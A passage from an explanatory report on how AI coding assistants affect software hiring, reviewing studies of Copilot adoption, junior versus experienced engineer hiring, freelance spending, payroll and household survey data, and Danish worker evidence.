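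Sumner lists 19 faults that the rewrite introduced and the tests missed, all since fixed. In one, a line of code looked the same in both languages, but Rust included it only in the version that developers test, not in the one that users receive. Finding such a fault takes someone who knows both languages well or a report from a user.

In the layered model, Bun's tests did much of the checking that usually limits output, so the extra code could become a finished product. Most software has no such tests and no older version to copy. For a new feature, somebody still has to decide what counts as correct, and a reviewer's judgement remains scarce. Where good tests exist, skill at line-by-line review loses much of its value, while skill at designing the tests and the agents' process becomes more valuable. Sumner could do both partly because he had written Bun's first version by hand, before AI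 assistants could have helped.

The agents' work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do it, and says the team would never have spent that time on it. So the agents didn't take anyone's job on this project.

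## Firms that adopted coding assistants: whom they hired

Nobody lost a job when agents rewrote Bun, but one project can't show whether employers hire differently once their engineers have AI. Several research teams have studied this by matching firms that adopted AI tools with LinkedIn career histories, which record when each firm hired someone and for what kind of job. Their headline results conflict. In one study, firms that bought GitHub Copilot became more likely to hire entry-level engineers, and in another they hired about 40% fewer junior engineers. Much of the conflict arises because firms choose whether to adopt AI tools, and the firms that do are unusual.

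### Opposite answers from the same firms

Raymond and Dillon used GitHub's licence records to identify which companies had bought Copilot and in which month. Their sample is 5,414 companies based in the Americas or Europe that were already using GitHub to store and review code before January 2023, when Copilot for businesses went on sale. The companies average 8,284 staff and 47 years in business, and together they employ 38% of American programmers. By June 2025, 62% of the companies had bought Copilot.

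Companies that bought Copilot by mid-2025 differed from those that didn't before they bought it. In September 2022, the buyers averaged 10,754 employees and the non-buyers 4,218. Software engineers made up 6.9% of the buyers' staff, compared with 3.7% for non-buyers, and the buyers' workforces had grown by 10.5% in a year, compared with 5.4%. The buyers had also hired most heavily in the technology boom of 2021, so their hiring had further to fall when the boom ended. Technical hiring across the sample began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot for businesses existed.

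Raymond and Dillon compared buyers with non-buyers before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a simple method that other researchers have relied on. Relative to non-buyers, buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1%, which looks like evidence that AI destroys jobs, but their technical workforce grew by 6.7%, which looks like evidence that it creates them.

The boom alone can produce both results. Suppose two firms each start 2021 with 1,000 engineers and lose 100 a year. The first hires 300 people in 2021 and 100 a year after that, while the second hires 100 every year. By 2024 the first firm is hiring a third as many people as it did in 2021, and it has 1,200 engineers while the second has 1,000. If the first firm also bought Copilot in 2023, a careless reader comparing the two would wrongly conclude that Copilot cut hiring by two thirds and raised employment by a fifth.

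The results of such comparisons also vary from one analysis to another. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon reported no change in hiring after firms bought Copilot, and a rise of about 2% when they compared firms of similar size in the same industry. A similar regression in the November paper showed a fall of 3 to 5%.

This problem applies to the most encouraging study of the subject, *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* (2026). Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues, from LinkedIn and GitHub, found that firms with Copilot were 3 to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because they hired more beginners. The new hires listed about 5% more non-programming skills, such as communication and project management, and no fewer coding skills. Amor, in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*,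 adds that the study covered about 26,000 firms from 2018 to 2024, and that the increase was 6.6% for entry-level engineers.

Baird and colleagues compared each buyer with non-buyers that looked similar in the data. This accounts for recorded differences, such as size, but not for a firm's private plans. A firm that intends to double its engineering team has a good reason to buy Copilot and will hire more people whether or not the tool works. The researchers checked share prices and found no sign that buyers had better prospects. They also found larger effects where more of a firm's engineers had the tool, and Carpanelli told Amor that this result gave her the most confidence. But expanding firms would probably also buy more licences. Carpanelli agreed that early adopters aren't a random sample and that the rise in hiring partly reflects what kind of firms they are.

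The result also depends on how hiring is measured. Raymond and Dillon found no detectable effect of Copilot on whether firms hired any technical workers in a given month. The fall they report is in the number of people firms hired in the months when they were hiring. A large firm that cuts its intake from ten engineers a month to five would change only the second measure. The two studies therefore disagree less than their headline findings suggest, though they still point in opposite directions on beginners.

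The bias can also understate the benefits of adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) studied AI at American firms from 2010 to 2023, mostly before generative AI. The adopters were large, profitable firms, which usually grow slowly, so simple comparisons understated how much AI helped firms grow. To correct this, the study used the universities where each firm had long recruited. Some of those universities later produced many more AI graduates than others, which made AI cheaper to adopt for reasons unrelated to the firm's own prospects. With this correction, the estimated effects on firms' growth were about 30% larger. Studying Copilot requires a similar factor, unrelated to firms' prospects, that led some firms to buy it earlier than others.

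### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon found that push in the way large companies buy software. An engineer at a bank can't install a new tool on a work computer without approval. Lawyers have to read the contract, security staff have to check what happens to the bank's code, and somebody has to approve the budget. Gathering these people takes effort, but every company in the sample already did so on a schedule, usually once a year, to review its GitHub contract, and it was comparatively easy to add Copilot at that meeting.

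The researchers used the review dates GitHub had on file in December 2022, a month before Copilot for businesses went on sale, so no company had picked its date with Copilot in mind. A company reviewed in February 2023 had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before one reviewed in November. Among companies without Copilot, about 4% bought it in each month before their review, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after their reviews, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than companies not yet reviewed.

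Each month, the study compares hiring at companies that have had their review with hiring at companies that haven't, measuring each company against its own past. Both groups face the same interest rates and slump in technology hiring, so these cancel out. The groups also had similar hiring rates, growth, industries and shares of junior staff beforehand. They differed in size because GitHub's sales staff had long ago signed up their biggest customers early in the calendar year. Allowing large and small firms, or different industries, to follow separate trends changed the estimated effect on hiring by less than one percentage point.

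Twelve months after the review, technical hiring at reviewed companies was 7.6% lower than at companies still waiting for one. This figure averages over all reviewed companies, but the review changed Copilot adoption at only about one in five of them. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, those companies account for the whole fall, so their own hiring must have dropped by much more. The researchers estimated that drop by dividing the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. In their quarterly data, the result in logarithms is −0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34, a fall of 29%.

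The 29% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%. The 7.6% figure is more certain, since chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty, but until about ten months after the review the monthly estimates are smaller and could be noise. The estimated effect also changed between drafts. In July, Raymond and Dillon put the twelve-month effect on the companies that the review prompted to buy at 36%, and the equivalent monthly figure in November is 34%.

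Departures were 2.9% higher a year after the review, which is within the noise, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 12%. Technical headcount was 1.6% lower, which is also within the noise but roughly what the drop in hiring implies. The average company has 823 technical staff and hires 17.7 a month, so hiring 7.6% fewer means 16 fewer people over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. A study that looked only at headcount over the first year would therefore probably find no effect, even if the effect on new applicants was large.

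Companies also advertised about 14% fewer technical jobs a year after the review, though this estimate is weak. The jobs they advertised stayed open no longer than before. If companies had wanted as many engineers but struggled to find people with AI skills, the jobs should have stayed open longer.

### Could something else explain the fall?

Contract reviews might coincide with annual budgets, when companies reset their hiring plans anyway. To test this, Raymond and Dillon pretended that each review had happened a year earlier, before the business version of Copilot existed, and found no effect on hiring. The test is limited because it covers only two quarters after the pretend review. Hiring was about 3% lower by then, compared with 5% lower two quarters after the real reviews, and both differences could be noise. The timing of the real effect is better evidence against the budget explanation.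 The effect built up over the third and fourth quarters, as companies handed out licences, but a budget decision should have affected hiring sooner.

Accountants provide a stronger check. Nearly all the companies employ some, and a general hiring freeze or a purchase of office AI tools would affect their hiring too, but Copilot wouldn't. The companies hired no fewer accountants after their reviews. The July slides show the same for financial and investment analysts.

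Copilot also explains only part of the slump in hiring engineers. Between 2022 and 2024, technical hiring at the average company in the sample fell from 55 people a quarter to 39. This is also a fall of 29%, by coincidence, but it covers all companies and all causes. Raymond and Dillon attribute 10% of the fall to Copilot if they apply the average effect of a review to every company, 19% if they count only the kind of company that a review prompts to buy Copilot, and 51% if they assume that every buyer reacted as strongly as those companies. Even by the highest estimate, about half of the slump had other causes, which could include higher interest rates, excessive hiring during the pandemic and changes in how the United States taxes software research.

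### Scale, reallocation and productivity

The fall in hiring could have come through scale, reallocation or productivity, the three terms in Raymond and Dillon's accounting identity for labour demand. If T is a company's total software work, m a group's share of it and a the number of tasks each worker in the group completes, the company needs L = m × T / a workers in that group. After it adopts Copilot, the change is

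Δ ln L = Δ ln T + Δ ln m − Δ ln a

Suppose a company takes on 10% more software work after adopting Copilot. Juniors' share of the work drops from 50% to 40%, and each junior gets 25% more done, so the company needs about 30% fewer juniors (1.10 × 0.80 / 1.25 ≈ 0.70). Seniors' share rises from 50% to 60%, and each senior gets 15% more done, so it needs about 15% more seniors (1.10 × 1.20 / 1.15 ≈ 1.15).

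LinkedIn data show how many people a company employs and hires, but not how much software it writes, who writes it or how fast. A single estimate therefore can't identify which of the three changes caused a change in hiring. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same company removes one of the three, the change in the amount of software work. In the example, the ratio of juniors to seniors falls by 39% whether the company's software work grows by a tenth or by half. If hiring falls for juniors but holds up for seniors at the same company, tasks must have moved between the two groups, or AI must have saved more labour on one group's tasks than on the other's.

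### Code-heavy jobs and junior jobs

To find out which jobs lost hires, Raymond and Dillon measured how much of each job consists of coding. They collected LinkedIn descriptions that employees of the sampled companies had written of jobs they began between 2018 and 2022. They then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to estimate the share of duties in each description that involved writing, completing, testing, documenting, explaining or debugging code. They withheld the job title and employer from the model. A role's code intensity is the average of these estimates.

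| Role | Code intensity |
|---|---|
| Software engineer | 47% |
| Application developer | 36% |
| Data engineer | 33% |
| Quality-assurance engineer | 22% |
| Infrastructure engineer | 19% |
| Cybersecurity engineer | 15% |
| Systems engineer | 7% |
| Design engineer | 5% |

Design engineers score so low because most of those in this sample design chips, hardware and physical products. The scores measure what people chose to write about their jobs, not how many hours they spend on each task. Someone who spends half the week in meetings may not mention it.

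Code intensity and seniority predicted where hiring fell only in combination. Roles that scored one standard deviation higher on code intensity had 2% lower hiring a year after the review, which could easily be chance. Junior hiring across all technical roles fell by about as much as experienced hiring. The table below, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows the change in hiring a year after the review across all reviewed companies, whether or not they bought Copilot. It treats the first four roles in the list as code-heavy.

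| | Code-heavy roles | Other technical roles | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | −10% | +8% | −2% |
| Experienced | 0% | −5% | −2% |
| Average of the two | −5% | +1% | |

The fall in junior coding jobs offsets a rise in other junior jobs, so the pattern doesn't show up in the averages. The averages are also smaller than the 7.6% fall in total hiring because they give each role at each company the same weight. The individual cells are noisy, and the 8% rise in other junior jobs is weak evidence by itself. The evidence for a gap between the two kinds of junior job is much stronger. The gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and junior hiring fell in all four code-heavy roles and rose in all four others.

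At companies that the review prompted to buy Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by an estimated 40% or so, with an interval from a 72% fall to a 1% rise. The July estimate was a 45% fall. The estimates imply that the share of junior technical hires going into code-heavy roles falls from 72% to 52% at companies with Copilot, which amounts to about seven fewer junior hires in these roles per company each quarter.

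The paper describes hiring of experienced software engineers as unaffected, but the data are too imprecise to show this. The best estimate is a fall of about 15%, with an interval from a fall of 56% to a rise of 64%, so large changes are also possible. Overall, the results support the claim that juniors in coding roles did worse than other groups.

These results match the standard task model's prediction that junior jobs fall relative to senior ones. They go against the expertise model's prediction that junior jobs increase, unless losing tasks reduced junior hiring more than lower entry requirements raised it. Juniors seemed to gain the most speed from Copilot in Microsoft's trial, but their hiring fell the most at these firms.

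Juniors write slightly more code than experienced people in the same role, but this seems to explain little of the difference, because the result barely changed when Raymond and Dillon scored the two groups separately. They think the difference comes from how coding relates to the rest of the job. A junior's coding tends to arrive as separate tasks, such as the Norwegian tax function, which somebody else has specified and can check easily. An experienced engineer's coding is tied to choosing the design, knowing the business and answering to other teams. A company can therefore take the coding tasks away from a junior and leave little behind, but an experienced engineer who no longer types the code still has most of the job to do.

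Hampole and colleagues offer some support from other occupations and earlier kinds of AI. An occupation's share of a firm's employment fell by 14.5% over five years for each standard deviation increase in the average overlap between AI applications and the occupation's tasks. The share rose by 7.5% for each standard deviation increase in how concentrated that overlap was in a few tasks, because workers could spend the saved time on the others. By that reasoning, a job that is half coding and half something AI can't do should fare better than a job in which AI can do a fair part of everything.

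Experienced engineers' work may also have changed a lot even though companies hire them at a steady rate. Copilot saves them time on their own coding, which reduces the number a company needs. But they may also be checking AI-written code and doing tasks they used to give to juniors, which would increase the number needed. Hiring would stay steady if these effects roughly cancel.

### A different kind of experienced hire

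Three to four quarters after the review, newly hired experienced software engineers had been out of university for 1.3 years longer on average, compared with a typical 8.7 years before Copilot. The share of them with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Companies hired about 13% fewer people from outside into experienced jobs, while the number of these jobs they filled with their own people, including former interns, didn't measurably change. The experience and education of junior hires didn't shift in this way, and companies cut outside and inside recruitment of juniors by similar proportions.

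Raymond and Dillon read this as a sign that Copilot complements experience, formal training and knowledge of a particular company's systems. But companies could produce much of the same change just by hiring fewer of the less experienced engineers. Suppose a company used to hire 100 experienced engineers averaging 8.7 years since their degree, and then stops hiring 13 of them, who average two years. The other 87 average 9.7 years, so average experience rises by a year even though the company's demand for those 87 hasn't increased. This still raises the return to experience, but only by reducing demand for the less experienced. Veterans' pay would rise only if demand for them increased.

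The evidence on degrees and experience also has gaps. The LinkedIn data lack the degree year for 44% to 56% of technical jobs, depending on the group, and the degree level for 35% to 44%. The study has no pay data, so it can show how many people companies hired but not how much those who passed a stricter selection earned.

Companies could have responded by moving work abroad, which would also appear as a fall in hiring at home. Most companies in the sample have staff in India, and Raymond and Dillon found no shift in technical hiring towards it, but the estimates for India are too imprecise to support a stronger conclusion.

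### Large firms and early tools

For most of the study period, which ended in June 2025, Copilot at these companies meant autocomplete and a chat window. The agents that now edit whole programs or complete assigned issues had hardly reached large employers. Agents could take over more of the work that can be separated from the rest of a job, or move into more senior jobs that now combine coding with design. They could also make software cheap enough for companies to start many more projects. The Copilot results can't show whether agents will have these effects.

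Managers may also have based hiring on what they expected of AI rather than what it did for them. If they overestimated it, some of the lost hiring would come back. It could also come back if companies that stopped training juniors later run short of seniors. One year of data isn't enough to tell a temporary pause from a permanent change.

The companies are large and established, and software startups may behave quite differently. A startup with six engineers has little procurement to delay its purchase, and may use faster coding to take on customers instead of to avoid hiring. Even among large companies, the 29% and 40% figures apply to those that bought Copilot because a review made it convenient. The change in hiring may have been larger or smaller at companies that rushed to buy it.

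A beginner whom one company doesn't hire may find a job elsewhere, perhaps at a smaller firm or in systems engineering. But if the companies with Copilot win customers from their rivals, the rivals may hire fewer engineers too. The study compares companies with each other, so it can't measure the combined effect on the whole economy.

Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot. Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond has a fellowship from it. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company, since a tool that saves on junior salaries appeals to buyers and is unpopular with almost everyone else. The study design relies on GitHub's internal records of contract dates and licences, so other researchers can't simply rerun it. But they could apply the same method to another company's products, because most business software has contract dates of this kind.

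### Firms that advertised for AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) had no access to such records, but they also found evidence of a fall in junior hiring. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, they studied 281,111 American firms in all industries, averaging 124 employees. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to build the technology into its work. They searched nearly 200 million job advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering", then used a language model to pick out the advertisements that were for such a role. They found 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the firms but 16% of the jobs.

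From 2015 to 2022, junior employment moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. It began to fall at adopters in early 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, six quarters later. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. As in the Copilot study, the fall in junior employment came mostly from slower hiring. Juniors at adopters left their jobs less often than before, relative to juniors elsewhere.

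Unlike the Copilot study, this study also has direct evidence on tasks. The researchers matched 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks and looked at which tasks disappeared after ChatGPT's release. At adopters, tasks that AI can do became rarer in junior advertisements but not in senior ones. The gap between the most and least exposed tasks was roughly 15 to 17%, though the statistical evidence is modest. Tasks previously done by seniors didn't measurably move into junior advertisements, so juniors' share of the work shrank. This is evidence against the hope that beginners with AI would quickly take over harder work, though it only covers the period up to early 2025 and includes all occupations, not just software.

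The adopters again differ from other firms. They average 546 employees against 108, and 24% are in the information industry, against 6%. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm and allowed separate trends for juniors and seniors in each industry. They also tested whether adopters' junior staff are more sensitive to changes in interest rates and found no sign of it.

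The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at adopters as a whole began to fall within months of the end of 2022, when only around 500 of them had posted their first such advertisement. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. But when they aligned firms by the date of their first advertisement, junior employment did not fall before that date and was 8% lower two years after it. If firms had cut back in anticipation, some of the fall should have come before the first advertisement, unless the firms that adopted first account for most of it.

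Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, find that in occupations exposed to AI, advertisements for juniors fell much more than those for seniors after ChatGPT's release. But the gap had already opened in 2021 and 2022, during the recovery from COVID, and didn't widen abruptly at the release. Differences in how well jobs suit remote work account for the extra fall that would be attributed to ChatGPT in a before-and-after comparison. These findings cast the most doubt on studies that compare exposed occupations with others. They cast less doubt on Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose firms moved in parallel until 2022, and least on the Copilot study, because companies with February reviews started with much the same jobs as those with November reviews.

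The Copilot study is the best evidence that an AI coding assistant changed whom firms hired, although its estimates are imprecise. Evidence from firms that advertised for AI specialists covers a much wider range of employers but provides looser support. The positive results in Baird and colleagues are weaker evidence of cause, though the rise in other skills among new hires fits the idea that employers want engineers who can do more than code.

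### Freelancers

Freelance work is a useful comparison because firms can adjust it quickly. They can cut it by not ordering the next job, while cutting junior engineers' coding by halting recruitment takes longer. Freelance work also tends to be separable, as junior work is, because the client has to write down what they want before a stranger can do it.

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) tracked firms' spending on freelancers and AI through Ramp, Stevens's employer, whose cards and software other businesses use to pay their bills. The study covered firms that had paid for freelancers through marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr in early 2022. The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85%. More than half of the firms using the marketplaces in spring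 2022 had stopped three years later.

To link the fall in freelance spending to the rise in AI spending, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had relied on them little. The heavy users cut their freelance spending more and increased their AI spending more. Stevens estimates that they spent an extra 3 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, though the changes in spending shares that the paper reports (freelancers down 15 percentage points, AI up 0.8) imply about 5 cents. Firms that had relied on freelancers slightly less than the heavy users spent an extra 30 cents on AI for each dollar cut.

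The figures don't establish that AI does a freelancer's work for 3% of the price. A firm that spent most of its budget on freelancers in one quarter of 2022 may have been in the middle of an unusual project, in which case its freelance spending would have dropped with or without AI. Stevens notes that the heaviest users spent more on freelancers at the end of 2021 than in early 2022, so part of the decline may predate ChatGPT. Firms may also have abandoned some of the work or given it to their own staff. The AI spending figures leave out Google and Microsoft, and therefore Copilot, as well as the time engineers spend using the tools.

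The payments also don't show what work the freelancers did, so Stevens summarises studies of the freelance marketplaces. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found large falls in job posts for writing, coding and image creation. Another study found that demand for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50%, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or rose. Freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost work and earnings.

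Clients order less of the routine coding that a chatbot can now do, but as much or more of the programming needed to build AI into their products. A freelancer who only knows how to write routine scripts therefore faces a shrinking market, while the market for programmers who can connect a language model to a customer database may be growing.

One of the studies Stevens cites found that ChatGPT helped freelancers from other fields move into programming tasks. A translator who has lost clients can now offer to build a simple website. This helps the translator, but it adds to the supply of people doing basic programming just as clients are ordering less of it, which would push prices down further.

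## Payroll and household data on programmers' jobs

Household surveys count people wherever they work, so they can show whether beginners whom some companies turn away find work elsewhere, which comparisons between companies can't. Payroll records are less complete but still cover millions of employees. Both sources rarely record who uses AI, so researchers compare occupations in which AI could do a lot of the work with occupations in which it could do little. The results therefore also reflect any other differences between the two groups.

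### A gap among the youngest workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms employing over 26 million people. They follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. Payroll records have an advantage over job advertisements because they count people who were hired, whereas AI may lead employers to advertise jobs they have little intention of filling.

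The researchers measure exposure using GPT-4's ratings of how much a language model could help with each of an occupation's tasks, then sort the occupations into fifths. Software developers are in the most exposed fifth, along with accountants, receptionists, telemarketers and chief executives. Because these are common jobs, that fifth of occupations held 38% of workers in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

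Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. AI has therefore not caused mass displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is now at 89% of its starting level, 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

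The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell at least as much in those jobs as in the least exposed ones. Firms that adopted AI also hired more slowly, without extra departures.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures every month, reports large declines in software developers' employment at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth at all older ages. Richardson reports for ADP in *Canaries Dashboard* that, across all ages and all occupations highly exposed to AI, employment in July 2026 was only 0.1% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% higher in the least exposed occupations.

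### How firm the 19% is

The 19% isn't comparable with the study's 2025 headline figures, which were a 13% fall in the first version and 16% in a later one. Those came from regressions with firm controls, which compare exposed and unexposed young workers at the same firm in the same month. If a retailer freezes all hiring, it takes on fewer junior programmers and fewer warehouse staff, and only the difference between the two declines affects the estimate. The 19% has no such control. Measured the same way as the 19%, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four points in a year, rather than the six suggested by a comparison with the original 13%.

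The estimate with firm controls has weakened for the most exposed fifth, which includes software developers. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply the original sample rules to the current data, the fall in this group is less than half as large as in the first version and could easily be due to chance. The fall in the next fifth, which includes lawyers, graphic designers and many kinds of manager, has held up at about 12%. With looser rules that admit smaller firms, both falls are statistically significant, at about 7% in the most exposed fifth and 11% in the next.

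Some of the change comes from how the researchers handle missing job titles. About 30% of workers have no title on record, and the researchers now fill the gap with the same worker's previous title or, failing that, a later one. With this method, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth has fallen by 12% since November 2022. The fall is 7% if they use only earlier titles and 8% if they fill in nothing. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, that the sensitivity of the estimates raises legitimate questions about how much of the gap AI caused.

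Controlling for education changes the estimate more than any other control does. At firms observed since 2018, young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations diverged by 18 percentage points, but by only 9 after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, this control removes part of AI's effect. If graduate jobs suffered for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is closer to the truth. The data can't separate these explanations well because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates.

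The payroll sample also leans towards large, surviving firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the payroll data but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a nationally representative Census Bureau survey. The two sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where most software companies and contractors are, the gap was 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey, and employment of young people in the most exposed jobs fell by 6% in the payroll data and 8% in the survey. The payroll evidence is therefore more trustworthy for programmers than for the economy as a whole.

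### Occupations where people hand work to AI

The same researchers also sorted occupations by how people use AI in them. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model, Claude, by task and style of use. It counts a conversation as automation if the person hands over the whole task or keeps pasting in error messages for Claude to fix. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the person refines a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or has their own work checked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now call augmentation complementary use.

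The table shows how much employment changed from November 2022 to June 2026 for each additional standard deviation of either kind of use. Each column holds the other kind of use and total use constant.

| Age | More automation | More complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

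The falls at ages 22 to 30 and the rise at 41 to 49 are unlikely to be chance. Newer Claude data, from September 2025 to April 2026, give similar results for these groups. There is no obvious reason why interest rates or a general slump would affect occupations according to how people interact with a chatbot, so this is some of the better evidence that AI is involved.

The labels can mislead, though. A developer who spends an hour improving a design with Claude counts as a complementary user, but if that hour saves the firm from hiring a second developer, AI has substituted for that person. Asking Claude for a finished function counts as automating, even if cheaper code leads the firm to start more projects and hire more developers. The classification is also unreliable in occupations where few people use Claude. In the March 2025 data, general maintenance and repair workers rank among the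 most complementary users, alongside chief executives, probably because the data include few of their conversations. The comparison is between occupations, so it doesn't show whether an engineer who mostly debugs with AI fares differently from one who mostly designs.

### Jobs moved more than pay

Basic salaries in the payroll records barely diverged between more and less exposed jobs. Among people who stayed with the same employer, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure, while for older recruits it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. These differences are small next to the gap of about 20 points in young people's employment.

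Young software developers' average pay rose somewhat faster than that of older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference had shrunk by the end of the study period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms mainly cut hiring of lower-paid juniors, which would raise the average. A smaller supply of young developers would also raise pay while reducing employment.

Basic salary excludes bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in well-paid software jobs, so some changes in pay could be missing from salary data. Employers are also slow to cut salaries. The return to beginners' programming skills can fall a long way through reduced hiring alone, even if employed programmers' salaries don't change. The expertise model predicted roughly the opposite for a junior whose coding an agent takes over, with lower pay and more jobs.

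### A slowdown among programmers of all ages

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve, study how programmers as a whole have fared. They use the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate, and define coders as people in the occupations for which programming matters most. They chose this group because computing and mathematical occupations account for more than a third of conversations with Claude but only 3.4% of the workforce. They argue that any effect of AI on employment should appear first among coders.

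Employment of coders has kept growing since November 2022, but much more slowly. Growth also slowed at technology companies, where coders are concentrated. To account for this, Crane and Soto calculate how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same share of coders on its staff as it grew or shrank.

Suppose there are 1,000 coders, 400 at software contractors and 600 at banks. Over a year, total employment falls by 5% at the contractors and grows by 2% at the banks. If coders' share of employment in each industry stayed the same, the contractors would have 380 coders and the banks 612, for a total of 992, a fall of 0.8%. If the survey count is 960, a fall of 4%, then changes in the industries' total employment account for 0.8 points of the fall, and the other 3.2 points are specific to coders.

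With this control, coders' employment grows about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it did before ChatGPT. If it grew by 2% a year instead of 5%, for example, after three years there would be about 8% fewer coders than there would otherwise have been, even though the total had risen. The payroll data, which show employment shrinking for the youngest developers and growing for older ones, are consistent with this.

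Crane and Soto checked the method on past cases where they knew whether an occupation or an industry had suffered a shock. The method assumes that a shock to an industry changes all its occupations in proportion, which may not have been true of the 2021 boom. Suppose a bank hired 200 extra engineers that year but no extra tellers, and then let the number of engineers gradually fall back. The bank's total staff would hardly change, so the method would count the decline as a problem specific to coders. Higher interest rates could cause the same error if firms postpone new software but keep their existing systems and branches running.

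The survey also counts people by occupation rather than skill. A developer who becomes a product manager and builds prototypes with an AI agent is left out of the count of coders, as is a marketing analyst who now writes programs. Crane and Soto note that coders may be well suited to other occupations, in which case a slower rise in coding jobs would overstate the harm to people who can code.

### Two studies that find little

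If young people were struggling to get into jobs exposed to AI, unemployment among new graduates might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the same household survey, among 22- to 25-year-olds with a bachelor's degree who were no longer studying. This group's unemployment rate is normally nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the researchers compared summer 2026 with the four previous summers. They found no unusual rise, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.

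The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for work, so Fairlie and Wu also calculated a rate that includes graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking. This broader rate was nearly two points higher, but it didn't increase significantly in 2026 either.

The result is good evidence against a sudden crisis among graduates in general, but much weaker evidence about programmers. Suppose one graduate in twenty wants a software job and a fifth of those fail to get one. If everyone who failed became unemployed, the unemployment rate for all graduates would rise by one point. If half of them took other work, it would rise by half a point, which a survey of this size could easily miss. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop also counts as employed. And because the comparison summers include 2023 to 2025, any damage done by then would be part of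 the baseline.

Unlike the American data, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) identifies which workers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 highly exposed occupations including software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used AI chatbots already earned more than others before ChatGPT's release, but their earnings grew no faster afterward. Two years after the release, the data rule out any average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day.

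Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed their total hours and recruitment no differently from other workplaces. Early-career employment fell in several of the occupations, including software development, as it did in the United States, but it fell no more where employers encouraged chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a 0.6-point fall in the early-career share of employment, or almost a quarter.

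This result seems to conflict with the Copilot study, in which a coding assistant cut junior hiring in code-heavy roles. The two may differ partly because about 40% of Danish workers used chatbots at work even where their employers did nothing to support it, so the workplaces Humlum and Vestergaard compared differed less in chatbot use than it seems. Slower hiring also shrinks a workforce gradually, by only 1.6% in the first year of the Copilot study, and the Danish test, which rules out effects above 2%, could miss a decline that small. The Danish estimates for software developers alone are also imprecise. Most importantly, the records end in December 2024, before interactive agents arrived. Adopters and non-adopters would also look alike if employers everywhere stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

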